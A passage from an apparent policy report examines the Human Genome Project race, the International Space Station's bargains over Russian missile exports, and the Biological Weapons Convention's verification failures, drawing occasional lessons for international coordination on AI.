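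### What Celera's restrictions cost

Between 2001 and 2003 Celera sold access to genes that it had sequenced but the public centres had not. Academics could use the data free for non-commercial research, within limits, but anyone who wanted to develop a product needed a licence. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, even though everybody knew that the public project would release the same genes by 2003.

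Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, used this episode to measure how such restrictions affect later research. Of 27,882 known genes, 1,682 were subject to Celera's terms for some time. She compared these with other genes sequenced in 2001. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers linking each Celera gene to a trait or disease, compared with 2.1 for the others. About 3% of the Celera genes had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others.

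That comparison could mislead, because some public laboratories had deliberately sequenced medically important genes first, leaving less important ones to Celera. Williams therefore ran two more tests. She followed the same genes over time and found that publications rose once a gene entered the public domain. She also compared two groups of Celera genes, the 1,047 that the public centres re-sequenced in 2002 and the 635 they re-sequenced in 2003. The genes' earlier research history did not predict which group they fell into, so which genes spent an extra year under restrictions was close to random. Annual publications on the two groups later converged, but less was still known about the second group. Together, her estimates suggest that the restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30%.

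This is much better evidence than the anecdotes on either side, but it covers only 6% of genes. If those genes were typical, a 20 to 30% loss on them would amount to 1 to 2% across the whole genome. The damage was small because the public project kept going and ended Celera's hold on those genes within two years. If Congress had shut the project down in 1998, Celera could have imposed its terms on far more of the genome for far longer.

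### Did the rival speed the project up?

Williams takes Celera's entry as given and does not draw the usual lesson that competition forced a slow public consortium to hurry. She points out that if Celera's entry did bring the sequence forward, the gain might outweigh the harm from Celera's restrictions.

The timing is suggestive. Before May 1998 the public project had no plan for a draft. Its scientists first said that there was no race, and that Celera would produce at best a "rough draft" full of holes (Smaglik, 1998, *Human Genome Project Deadline Moves Up Two Years, to 2003*). A few months later they announced a "working draft" of their own, due at about the same time as Celera's, and then brought that date forward by another 18 months.

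The managers had other explanations. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Plan Highlights* credits the 2003 date to better technology, experience from the pilot projects and the contribution of foreign partners. They had an obvious motive for denying that a company had pushed them, but some of what they said checks out. Sulston, Waterston and Eric Lander, who led three of the biggest centres, had been calling for a dramatic acceleration since the mid-1990s. When Celera appeared, Wellcome was already considering a request from the Sanger Centre to go faster, according to yourgenome's *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?*

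Federal spending didn't jump much either. In Oak Ridge's figures, the American budget grew by about 12% a year from 1994 to 1998 and by about 9% a year over the next two years. Extra money for the project as a whole can't explain the acceleration on the American side, though NIH did concentrate its sequencing grants on a few large centres.

Sequencing was also getting much cheaper, as the planners had intended from the start. *Human Genome Research* explains that the methods of 1990 could have done the job, but too slowly and expensively, so the project spent its early years trying to make them 10 to 20 times more efficient. By March 1999 the leading centres had reached 20 to 30 cents per base, and by late 2002 the cost was under nine cents. At those rates, three billion bases would have cost about $750 million in 1999 and under $270 million in 2002. A project whose costs fall this quickly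 will look slow in its first half and fast in its second, even without a rival.

The two explanations are hard to separate because Celera's parent company, Perkin-Elmer, made some of the machines. Its Applied Biosystems division sold its new automated sequencers to the public centres and also supplied Celera, which ran 300 of them (Weitzman 2001, *The Celera paper*). Perkin-Elmer would presumably have sold the machines anyway, but competing with the public project gave it more reason to get them working.

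Most likely, the technology made an early draft possible and Celera settled an existing argument within the project about whether to produce one. Celera probably brought the draft forward by a year or more, but its effect on the finished sequence is much less clear. The target date for the finished sequence moved from 2005 to 2003 in the autumn of 1998, when costs were already falling, and stayed there even after the consortium moved up the draft. Because the centres released data daily, scientists would have had a growing share of the genome to work with anyway.

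The public scientists temporarily gave up some quality for speed. In the draft, a typical base sat in an unbroken stretch of about 82,000 bases, compared with 27 million in the 2003 version. Anyone looking for a disease gene in 2001 had to put up with the gaps, nearly all of which the public centres later closed. They could leave this work until later because a gap in a sequence harms nobody in the meantime. The genome race is therefore a poor guide to a race in which haste leads AI developers to skip safety work, since a dangerous AI system may do damage before anyone finishes the tests.

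### The budget for ethics

From the beginning, the two American agencies set aside 3 to 5% of their genome budgets to study the ethical, legal and social effects of the research. Collins and colleagues call the Human Genome Project the first large scientific project to do so. Researchers in the programme drafted model language for laws against genetic discrimination, and many of the more than 40 US states with such laws drew on it. The programme also taught the basics of genetics to over 3,000 judges.

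There is no sign that the race cut this share. Because it was a percentage, the money probably rose with the budget. A share of 3 to 5% came to $9 million to $15 million in 1998 and $13 million to $22 million in 2003. Congress later required NHGRI to spend at least 5%.

The race left the ethics researchers with less time than they had planned for. They had expected a finished sequence in 2005, but most of the genome was online by the middle of 2000. Their programme paid for studies, workshops and model laws, but they had no say over when the centres released a sequence. The Bermuda Principles required release within 24 hours.

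## The International Space Station, Russian missile exports and China's own station

The International Space Station (ISS) is a laboratory that orbits about 400 kilometres above the Earth. Its partners are the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and 11 European countries, and crews have lived there continuously since November 2000. Russia joined in 1993 as part of a wider bargain in which it also agreed to limit its missile technology exports, whereas members of ITER and the Human Genome Project took on duties only within those projects. The station therefore shows what happens when a government uses a joint project to obtain restraint in another field.

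### Schedules and costs

In January 1984 Ronald Reagan gave NASA ten years to build a space station that would always have a crew on board, and told the agency to look for foreign partners. NASA estimated the cost at $8 billion, excluding launches. Japan, Canada and nine European countries joined in 1988, after three years of negotiations. By 1993 Congress had given the programme $11.4 billion, but NASA had built little hardware and launched none. Most of the money had gone on designing and redesigning the station, according to *Space Stations*, a briefing for Congress (Smith, 2005).

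In 1993 President Clinton gave NASA 90 days to find a cheaper design, and the programme survived in the House of Representatives by a single vote, according to SpaceRef. In September the White House announced that Russia, which had been running space stations since 1971, would become a partner. NASA then replaced its own design with a joint one.

| | 1984 plan | 1993 plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
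| Permanent crew | By 1994 | – | November 2000 |
| Assembly complete | – | June 2002 | 2011 |
| End of operations | – | 2012, with a possible five-year extension | 2030 at the earliest |
| NASA's construction cost, without launches | $8 billion | $17.4 billion, on top of the $11.4 billion already provided | About $30 billion by 2001, before cuts |

The first two modules of the station were launched in 1998. The completion date of 2011 refers to the US segment, whose last large parts American shuttles delivered that year. Russia did not add its main laboratory, Nauka, until 2021.

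The permanent crew that Reagan wanted in orbit within ten years arrived after almost 17, or 1.7 times as long as planned. Measured from the 1993 redesign, assembly took about twice as long as planned. Relative to its schedule, the station was slower than the Human Genome Project, at about 0.85 times the planned duration, and faster than ITER, at three times.

Working with Russia explains some of the delay. Clinton's officials first said that Russian participation would speed up the station by two years and save $4 billion, but by April 1994 NASA had cut those estimates to 15 months and $1.5 billion. Congress's auditors, the GAO, calculated that the partnership would also cost NASA $1.8 billion, which would cancel out the savings. Zvezda, the first module that Russia itself had to pay for, was more than two years late because Russia was short of money.

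But NASA had spent nine years redesigning the station before Russia joined. The longest single interruption came after the shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, when NASA grounded its other shuttles for 30 months. Russian spacecraft carried all the crews and cargo during that time, and without them the partners would probably have had to leave the station empty.

The smaller partners had more reason to complain about the United States. In 2001 NASA cancelled or postponed several parts of the station to stay within a spending cap. One was a vehicle for bringing crews home in an emergency, and without it only three people could live on board instead of seven. Europe, Japan and Canada had expected some of the extra places for their own astronauts, but they had no way to make Congress pay for those places.

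### Easy to leave on paper

The partners' 1998 agreement makes withdrawal much simpler than the ITER treaty does. *Article 28 Withdrawal*, in the space law collection of Japan's space agency, JAXA, lets any state leave at any time on one year's written notice. The partners must then "endeavor to reach agreement" on the conditions, but the article sets no exit fee and does not require the departing state to pay for unfinished work. Some duties on liability and exchanged data continue after withdrawal. If Canada, which supplies the station's robotic arm, leaves, it must hand over the hardware, drawings and spare parts needed to keep its equipment working, and the United States must compensate it.

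Canada nearly left before that agreement existed. Its new prime minister decided in February 1994 to end the country's role, then settled for a reduced one. No partner has withdrawn since 1998.

The station also ran for a while without a treaty in force between its two main builders, the United States and Russia. According to Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, the agreement took effect between them in March 2001, four months after the first crew moved in, and for the European partners in 2005. Engineers had made the United States and Russia depend on each other well before the agreement took effect.

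Congress had wanted to avoid that dependence. It said in 1993 that Russian participation should "enhance and not enable" the station, but Smith concluded that the design could only be described as enabled by Russia. Russian Progress cargo ships pushed the station back up as it slowly lost height, Zvezda housed the crew, and Russia's Soyuz capsule was the only lifeboat. Russia also depends on the United States, because the American segment supplies most of the station's electricity. NASA acknowledged in a statement quoted by Fortune (2023) that neither side could then run the station without the other.

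At least one American and one Russian must be on board the station at all times to operate their countries' segments. Since 2022 each country has therefore flown the other's astronauts on its spacecraft without charge. If an accident grounds one country's vehicles, the other can still carry crew from both.

### What Russia threatened and what it did

| Date | What Russian officials said | What followed |
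|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | After Western sanctions over Crimea, Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Rogozin said Russia would not keep the station going beyond 2020 | In 2015 Russia agreed to continue to 2024 |
| Early 2022 | Rogozin, by then head of the space agency Roscosmos, threatened to stop working with other countries on the station because of sanctions over Ukraine | Joint operations continued |
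| July 2022 | His successor, Yuri Borisov, said Russia would leave "after 2024" | In April 2023 Russia committed itself to 2028 |
| August 2025 | Dmitry Bakanov, the next head, said the two countries had agreed to run the station only until 2028 | In July 2026 Russia committed itself to 2030 |

Each time, Russia stayed longer than its officials had said it would. Some of their statements were vague enough to allow this. SpaceNews quotes Sergei Krikalev, a senior Roscosmos official, as saying a month after Borisov's announcement that "after 2024" could mean 2025, 2028 or 2030.

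Technical dependence is one explanation. Another is that Russia had nowhere else to send its cosmonauts, having brought down its own station, Mir, in 2001. A new Russian station would make it possible to test the two explanations separately, because Russia would then have somewhere else to send them. First Deputy Prime Minister Denis Manturov told Russia's upper house of parliament in October 2026 that deployment of the new station's modules should begin in 2028, according to Sputnik's *俄副总理：俄正在与伙伴国讨论国际空间站延期运行至2032年的问题* (2026). In the same speech he said that Russia was discussing with its partners whether to keep the ISS going until 2032, which suggests he doesn't expect a replacement soon.

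Russia and the United States have stayed partners on the station, but they have not got on well. *Russia's space chief visits Washington for first face-to-face talks* (Isachenkov, 2025) reported that when Bakanov visited the United States in the summer of 2025, the heads of the two agencies met in person for the first time in more than seven years. The agencies also disagree about how dangerous the air leaks in a Russian tunnel on the station are. In June 2026, five of the seven people on board had to shelter in an American capsule while the other two prepared for repairs, according to *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030* (2026).

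The end date is still open, now mainly because of the United States. Manturov's office says Russia and the United States have a joint programme for winding down flights in late 2030, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026). Spaceflight Now (2025) reports that SpaceX has a contract worth up to $843 million for the vehicle that will guide the station into the Pacific. But NASA wants to rent room on commercial stations afterwards, and those don't exist yet. GAO's *Low-Earth Orbit* (2026) says NASA must decide in 2027 whether they will be ready or whether to keep the ISS longer.

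Congress may partly settle the matter first. On 8 December 2026 the House and Senate committees that oversee NASA published a compromise bill, which is not yet law. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said in its *NASA Authorization Act of 2026 Ensures U.S. Will Remain Global Leader* (2026) that the bill extends the station's operations through 2032. However, according to Smith's *House and Senate Committees Release New NASA Authorization Bill* (2026), the text requires a continuous human presence in low orbit until September 2032 without saying that this must be on the ISS.

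### The rocket engines for India

Cryogenic engines burn liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen and get more thrust from each kilogram of fuel than other chemical rockets. India wanted them for launching heavy satellites but could not build them, so in January 1991 its space agency, ISRO, signed a contract with Glavkosmos, the Soviet agency that sold space technology abroad. India would get two flight-ready rocket stages and the technology to make its own, according to The Week (2026).

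The United States objected under the rules of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a group of governments that restrict exports of missile technology. Neither India nor the Soviet Union belonged to it. American officials did not mind India buying finished engines, but they objected to the transfer of know-how, which they thought India could use for missiles. Russia and India replied that the engines were useful only for peaceful purposes. Their argument had some merit, because liquid hydrogen fuel boils away and crews have to load it shortly before launch, a serious drawback in a weapon.

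In May 1992 the United States imposed sanctions on both agencies. For two years neither could sell anything to the United States, win American government contracts or buy American goods that needed an export licence. A State Department briefing kept online by the Federation of American Scientists shows that Washington said from the start that it might waive the sanctions if the deal ended.

Sanctions alone did not end Russia's sale of missile technology to India. In June 1993 the Clinton administration threatened more sanctions but also offered Russia the prospect of "billions" in space contracts, including the chance to launch American commercial satellites. In mid-July Russia agreed to freeze the sale, renegotiate it without the know-how and apply to join the MTCR, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russia to Scale Back Missile Technology Sale to India* (1993). On 2 September Vice President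 Al Gore announced that Russia would become a partner in the space station and abide by the MTCR's rules. The United States would pay Russia $400 million for its cooperation on the station.

Russia had said that restructuring the Indian contract would cost it $400 million. The match is unlikely to be a coincidence, and Smith thinks the MTCR was a primary motive for inviting Russia. But Clinton's officials had other reasons, such as supporting Russia's economy and keeping its rocket engineers in peaceful work. The money also paid for months-long stays on Mir that NASA wanted, by seven American astronauts between 1995 and 1998.

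The generosity of the offer depends on the value of the Indian contract, and reports of that value differ. Press reports in 1993 put it at $350 million. The Week gives 2.35 billion rupees, or about $130 million at the January 1991 exchange rate. If the lower figure is right, the United States paid Russia about three times what the contract was worth.

Yuri Koptev, the head of Russia's space agency, defended the exchange to parliament as good business. He said staying on good terms with the United States would bring in about $600 million, against $350 million from India, and would remove a possible competitor in launching satellites, according to India Environment Portal's *Russia's selfish volte face* (1993). Many members of parliament were furious. One group accused the government of trading the country's interests for American political support, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Russians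 Up in Arms About Cancellation of Rocket Deal* reported. Koptev's own agency would receive the station money, which gave him a stake in the bargain and gave the United States a powerful ally inside the Russian government.

### The Iran Nonproliferation Act and its waivers

Russia formally joined the MTCR in 1995. A year later, reports emerged that Russian organisations were helping Iran build ballistic missiles by providing training, materials, test equipment and engine technology. A US commission concluded in 1998 that this help had "greatly accelerated" Iran's programme, and Iran test-fired its medium-range Shahab-3 missile that summer. Squassoni and Smith (2005), in *The Iran Nonproliferation Act and the International Space Station*, describe how Congress responded.

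By then NASA had paid Russia about $800 million for station-related work, twice the amount announced in 1993. Congress tried to use these payments as a means of enforcement by unanimously passing the Iran Nonproliferation Act, which Clinton signed in March 2000. Section 6 banned further American payments to Russia's space agency for the station unless the president found that Russia's policy was to oppose such exports to Iran, that Russia had shown a sustained effort to prevent them, and that neither the space agency nor any organisation under it had made a forbidden transfer for at least a year. The act allowed narrow exceptions, such as when the crew was in immediate danger.

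No president had made those findings by 2005, so the law still prevented NASA from paying Russia for places on Soyuz capsules. Russia owed NASA 11 Soyuz flights under a 1996 agreement, but the last of these would return in April 2006, and Russia would charge for places after that. Without a Soyuz as a lifeboat, Americans could have stayed on the station only while a shuttle was docked there.

Congress relented in November 2005 and allowed purchases until the start of 2012. It waived the penalty even though its bill, the *Iran Nonproliferation Amendments Act of 2005* (2005), opens by citing the CIA's finding that Russian organisations were still supplying missile technology. In September 2008, weeks after Russia's war with Georgia, lawmakers extended the waiver to July 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Extending NASA's Exemption from the Iran, North Korea, and Syria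 Nonproliferation Act* (2008). In 2013 they extended it to the end of 2020, and *NASA Wins Extensions For Buying Soyuz Seats, Enhanced Use Leasing* reports a later extension, when the new American capsules were behind schedule.

In 1993 Russia needed American money, so the threat to withhold it was credible. By 2005 the United States was about to need Russian spacecraft more than Russia needed any single payment. NASA retired the shuttle in 2011 and bought all its seats to orbit from Russia for the next nine years. This dependence kept Russia in the station through two rounds of sanctions, but it also made it very hard for the United States to use the station to punish Russia.

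### How far the bargain worked

The United States got what it asked for on the Indian contract. Russia supplied India with seven engines and kept the technology, as the Takshashila Institution's *India Russia space Cooperation* confirms. ISRO then sped up work on its own engine, according to FlightGlobal. The first launch with that engine failed in 2010, and ISRO succeeded in January 2014, more than 20 years after the settlement.

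The bargain doesn't account for all of those 20 years, because Indian engineers would have needed time to master the technology even with Russian help. Some American officials also suspected that Russia had handed over a good deal of it before the freeze, which the State Department denied. Still, the bargain probably delayed India by many years. The missing know-how probably held back India's satellite launches a lot but did very little to slow its missiles, which was the stated purpose, because its long-range Agni missiles burn solid fuel. According to press reports collected by the Wisconsin Project, which tracks the spread of weapons, Russians also helped India with a submarine-launched missile from the mid-1990s.

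The results for wider Russian exports are mixed. A State Department official said in 2003 that cooperation with the United States had led to some improvements in Russia's export controls. Russia had updated its lists of restricted goods, extended its laws to cover know-how, and given its export control department power to enforce them. Koptev tightened security at many organisations under his agency. But the CIA reported that Russian organisations were still supplying missile goods and know-how to Iran, India and China that year, and that enforcement was lax. Iran's Shahab-3 progressed more slowly than American analysts had feared in 1998, though nobody has shown that the law was the reason.

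The Indian contract was easy to target because it was a single public deal and the agency on the selling side stood to gain from the station. Help for Iran, however, came from many organisations, and some of the suspected suppliers answered to the defence and atomic energy ministries, which got nothing from NASA. Similarly, a government that offered a share in a joint AI project in exchange for restraint could probably stop a large, visible sale of AI chips. It would find it much harder to stop engineers from passing on training methods, especially if their employers had no stake in the project.

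The restraint was also temporary. In December 2025 Russia agreed to transfer the full technology for a different, more powerful rocket engine to India, according to Business Today's *Game-changer for ISRO* (2025).

### China's separate station

China never became a partner, although it had expressed interest, as Wikipedia's *Politics of the International Space Station* notes. In 2007 a Chinese vice-minister said publicly that his country hoped to join, but the United States was unwilling. In April 2011 Congress passed the Wolf Amendment, which bars NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China's government or Chinese-owned companies unless Congress specifically authorises it. China has since built its own station, Tiangong. It launched the core module in April 2021 and finished the basic three-module station in late 2022.

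China planned its own space station too early for American exclusion to explain the decision. Its leaders approved a three-stage programme of human spaceflight, ending in a permanent station, in 1992, a year before the United States invited Russia. The Chinese government approved the station's construction in September 2010, seven months before the Wolf Amendment.

A better version of the argument is based on the years before the law. By 2007 the United States was plainly reluctant to include China, and this may have helped the people in Beijing who wanted to go ahead alone. If China had been offered a module on the ISS, it might have built its own station later, or a smaller one, but there's little reason to think it would have given up the project. Russia is planning a national station while still a partner in the ISS, and ITER's members run their own fusion programmes. Exclusion most likely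 confirmed China's existing plan and removed the main alternative.

China also assembled Tiangong quickly, in about a year and a half, while the ISS took 13 years from its first launch. The comparison overstates the advantage of building alone, because Tiangong has roughly a quarter of the ISS's mass and China had already tested the technology on two smaller laboratories. China approved the project in 2010 and aimed to finish around 2020. From approval to completion, it took about 1.2 times as long as planned, which is still a better record than that of the ISS or ITER.

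China built Tiangong outside the ISS partnership, but this did no harm to the ISS, whose partners never set out to have the only station. A joint AI project meant to control the pace of development would be much more vulnerable if it left out a country that already had the plans, money and engineers to build alone. The space case gives no reason to expect such a country to stop. The partners would also lose a working relationship with it. NASA and Roscosmos have kept running the ISS together throughout the war in Ukraine, while NASA needs permission from Congress for bilateral work with China.

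The rivalry now also affects decisions about the ISS. Cruz presented the December bill as a way to win a "second space race with China". If the ISS comes down in 2030 before a commercial or Russian replacement is ready, Tiangong will be the only occupied station in orbit.

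## The Biological Weapons Convention and the secret Soviet programme

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promised not to make biological or toxin weapons, whereas the partners in the International Space Station never promised not to build another station. The convention took effect on 26 March 1975 and was the first multilateral treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention*. It is also the standard example of a treaty violated in secret, because the Soviet Union, which helped to write it, ran the largest biological weapons programme in history while it was a member.

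### What the convention bans and how states can leave

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins unless the type and quantity are justified for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". They also may not have equipment designed to deliver such agents or toxins as weapons. According to the treaty text published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, members had nine months after the treaty took effect to destroy any prohibited items they held or turn them to peaceful use.

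The ban therefore depends on purpose. A laboratory may grow a dangerous microbe to test a vaccine against it, but the same work breaks the treaty if the aim is a weapon. Article I contains no list of forbidden microbes and no limits on amounts. New discoveries in biology can't easily make such a text obsolete, but outsiders have nothing definite to measure.

The convention has no inspectors either. Members who suspect a violation can consult one another or ask the UN Security Council to investigate, according to a United Nations (2025) background paper. The Soviet Union had a veto in the Council, which Russia inherited. The encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention* lists only one formal complaint to the Council, made by Russia in 2022 about laboratories in Ukraine. The Council rejected Russia's call for an investigation.

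Since 1987 members have also exchanged annual reports on their relevant activities, but nobody checks the reports. More than 110 of the 186 members sent one in 2024, according to the U.S. State Department (2025). China has submitted one every year since 1989 without ever mentioning the weapons programme that the United States believes it had.

Article XIII lets a member withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests (English text in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1972). The member must give three months' notice, with its reasons, to the other members and the Security Council. It alone judges those reasons, and it owes nothing on leaving, unlike a state that withdraws from ITER.

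No member has ever used the convention's withdrawal clause, but this is weak evidence that members comply. A government that wants biological weapons has little reason to leave, because withdrawing would reveal its plans to every other state, while cheating as a member carries a low risk of discovery.

### Why the ban was easy to agree

Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968. Until then diplomats had dealt with them together with chemical weapons, which armies had used on a large scale and wanted to keep. The Soviet Union and its allies opposed the split until March 1971. By August the United States and the Soviet Union had submitted identical drafts. The treaty opened for signature in April 1972 and needed only 22 ratifications to enter into force, including those of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, according to a United Nations legal note. It entered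 into force about six and a half years after the British proposal, compared with 22 years for ITER.

The main reason for this speed is that the United States had already given up the weapons. President Nixon renounced them on 25 November 1969, and the army had destroyed its stocks by early 1973, two years before the treaty required it. Britain had abandoned its own offensive programme in the 1950s.

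Military planners doubted that biological weapons were much use. Disease takes days to disable an enemy, depends on the weather, and may spread to the attacker's own troops. The United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and Nixon's advisers also thought it dangerous to develop weapons that poorer countries might copy cheaply. A ban would take away very little that the United States needed and might stop others from acquiring a weapon that could threaten it.

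The convention is a poor guide to how quickly states could agree to limit advanced AI, because its members were banning something that the strongest of them had tried and decided it didn't need. The governments and companies leading in AI expect it to have enormous commercial and military value, and they are spending accordingly.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. The treaty required it to finish dismantling that programme by the end of 1975, but it was in the middle of a large expansion. In 1973 or 1974 the leadership set up Biopreparat, an organisation that made real medicines and vaccines and also provided civilian cover for weapons research. The armed forces also had their own laboratories.

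Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, has said that about 60,000 people worked in the whole programme at its height in the 1980s, roughly half of them in Biopreparat. His figures are estimates by an insider who later made a career of describing the programme, and they include support staff and people at sites with genuine civilian work. Even 30,000 would have been far more than any other country employed on biological weapons.

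Soviet leaders had several reasons to go ahead with the programme. Prominent scientists told them that the country had fallen behind in molecular biology, and military funding was the surest way to catch up. The generals wanted to keep a weapon they already had. Without inspections, the leaders could also expect not to be caught.

Many Soviet officials also believed that the Americans were cheating. They found it hard to imagine that a rival would give up such a weapon voluntarily, and they had no way to check. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, has argued that the United States strengthened this suspicion by using double agents to feed Soviet intelligence false reports of a secret American programme. Nobody knows how much the reports influenced the decision. By his own account, Alibek did not realise that the American programme had ended until he visited former American weapons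 sites with a Soviet delegation in December 1991.

So the lack of verification probably did harm both by making cheating safe and by preventing the United States from proving that it had complied. If the Soviet delegation had made its tour in 1975, some of the officials who supported the expansion would have lost their best argument, but the scientists and generals would still have had theirs.

The first public evidence of the Soviet programme came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a leak from a military laboratory and raised the matter in March 1980, but could not prove it. Some respected American scientists found the meat explanation plausible after Soviet doctors presented it to them in 1988.

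Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, was one of them. In 1992 he took a team to the city to find out. They interviewed families and mapped where the victims had been in early April. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military laboratory, and animals had died in villages further along the same line. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on one day shortly before people fell ill. Bad meat could not have produced this pattern. The team published its results in 1994, 15 years after the outbreak.

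By then defectors had exposed the programme itself. In January 1984 the United States had formally accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described a network far larger than Western intelligence had supposed. Alibek moved to the United States in 1992 and confirmed much of what Pasechnik had said.

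British and American leaders raised Pasechnik's evidence privately with Mikhail Gorbachev. In January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites, where the hosts denied everything. Russia's first president, Boris Yeltsin, confirmed in April 1992 that the programme had existed and ordered its end, 17 years after the treaty took effect.

The clean-up that followed was partial. In September 1992, Russia agreed with Britain and the United States to open its sites to visits, and the three countries exchanged some visits to civilian facilities. The talks collapsed in the mid-1990s over access to military ones. Western governments funded civilian research by former weapons scientists and the demolition of a large plant in Kazakhstan. The U.S. State Department now believes that Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it, and that the military laboratories are still closed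 to outsiders. If that is right, the dismantling that the treaty's drafters expected to take nine months is still unfinished after 51 years.

### Counting the defections

UNODA counts 189 members of the convention. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Biological weapons and health security threats* gives 190 after Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025. The State Department counts 186. Adding those two states makes 188, or 189 with Palestine, whose membership the United States disputes. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed but not ratified the convention, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance*.

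| Kind of case | States | Counted against | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | None | About 189 members | Certain |
| Proven secret violation | Soviet Union, South Africa | Members with the means, a number nobody knows | Certain for the Soviet Union, strong for South Africa |
| Programme by a state that had signed but not ratified | Iraq | All such signatories at the time | Certain |
| In violation, according to the United States in 2025 | Russia, North Korea | 186 members at the end of 2024 | Unproven in public, and both deny it |
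| Of concern to the United States in 2025 | China, Iran | The same 186 | Weaker still |

South Africa joined the convention in 1975, but its apartheid government ran a secret chemical and biological programme from the early 1980s. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission heard detailed testimony about it in 1998. The programme was tiny compared with the Soviet one and seems to have been meant largely for killing individual opponents. In 2002 a court acquitted the man who had run it, but few historians doubt that the programme broke the treaty.

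Iraq should be counted separately because it signed the convention in 1972 but did not ratify it until June 1991, after losing the Gulf War, so it was not a full member when it made its weapons. A state that has only signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose, which is a much vaguer duty than obeying it. After ratifying, Iraq hid the programme from UN inspectors for four years and disguised its main production plant as a civilian facility. If that concealment counts as a violation in its own right, there are three proven violators instead of two.

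Two violators among 189 members is about 1%, but most members never had or wanted a biological weapons programme. A stricter calculation uses only the five permanent members of the Security Council. Britain, France, the United States and the Soviet Union had all run offensive programmes, and the United States says that China had too. The Soviet Union undoubtedly broke the treaty. The State Department lists China only as a concern, but it also believes that China's programme continued until at least the late 1980s, after China joined the treaty in 1984. If it did, two of the five cheated, although five countries are very few from which to calculate a rate.

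The American accusations should be treated with caution. According to the Arms Control Association, an earlier edition, covering 2002 and 2003, named six states as having or pursuing biological weapons. Two of them, Cuba and Syria, are not listed in the 2025 edition. The United States also claimed in 2003 that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, but none were ever found. American intelligence has erred in the other direction too, missing most of the Soviet programme. On Iran, the State Department admits that it has difficulty telling permitted medical and defensive research from forbidden work.

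The United States does not list itself, but in 2001 American journalists revealed secret defensive projects that some arms control experts thought had come close to breaking the treaty or had broken it. Russia has made broader charges for years. In June 2026 its defence ministry said that newly declassified American documents were further evidence of Ukrainian violations, according to Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026). RFE/RL's *US Releases Information On Biolabs In Over 30 Countries, Including Ukraine* reports that the US intelligence director had released evidence of American funding for more than 120 laboratories, some of which study dangerous pathogens, in over 30 countries. Funding such research is legal under the convention if the purpose is peaceful, but Ukraine cannot easily clear itself without an inspector's report.

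The count also excludes undiscovered programmes, and the Soviet case gives a rough idea of how many there could be. The Soviet programme had tens of thousands of staff, but exposing it took an accident in a large city and then a senior defector, 14 years after the treaty took effect. A programme with a few hundred people and no accidents could easily have escaped notice.

### Why verification failed in 2001

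After the Soviet and Iraqi revelations, members spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have added verification to the treaty. Governments would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories. A new organisation would have sent inspectors on short, pre-announced visits to some of these sites, and members could have asked it to investigate a suspected violation. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said that rewriting could not fix it. At a review conference that December, the United States tried to end the negotiations formally, and the meeting broke up.

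The American objection to the protocol was partly technical. A factory that makes vaccines can also make weapons with much the same equipment, and it can be cleaned before inspectors arrive. Inspectors would therefore rarely catch violations, and a clean report might give false reassurance. The United States also had more trade and military secrets to lose than any other country, because it had the world's largest biotechnology industry and a big biodefence programme. American officials feared for their export controls too, which some developing countries wanted the protocol to loosen.

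European governments and other supporters replied that inspections could be useful without proving compliance. A government that cheated would have to lie in its declarations, keep the lies consistent for years and risk an investigation. Hosts would have been able to conceal commercial secrets during a visit. Chemical companies had faced the same worries but accepted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Supporters also thought that a government that suspected a violation needed some option between doing nothing and going to the Security Council.

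Evidence from real inspections partly supports both sides. UN inspectors in Iraq had far wider powers than the protocol would have granted, yet they needed four years to get an admission that Iraq had made biological weapons. They obtained it partly by showing that Iraq had imported far more supplies than its hospitals could have used. The 1991 visitors to the Soviet Union left convinced that they had seen a weapons programme, despite the denials, but Pasechnik had told them where to look.

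The protocol's short visits would probably have missed a careful violator unless an insider had talked. The draft might still have been worth adopting, because informants are more useful when inspectors have the right to check what they say. The American alternatives, mainly stricter national laws and better UN procedures for investigating suspicious outbreaks, would have done little about a secret weapons factory unless an accident there caused an outbreak.

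The other members could have adopted the protocol without the United States but chose not to. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, reports that some experts have since come to believe true verification is impossible, because an observer can't immediately tell legitimate research from a covert programme. Limits on AI raise a similar difficulty, since permitted and forbidden training can run on the same chips.

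### The working group and the American proposal

In 2022 the members set up a working group to strengthen the convention, with verification as one of its seven subjects. It was due to finish in December 2025 but did not. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) reported that the annual meeting of members that followed lasted one day instead of three because Russia blocked the agenda. After three years of talks, the members were still discussing a draft report that included a proposal for another working group to develop verification measures, possibly including legally binding ones.

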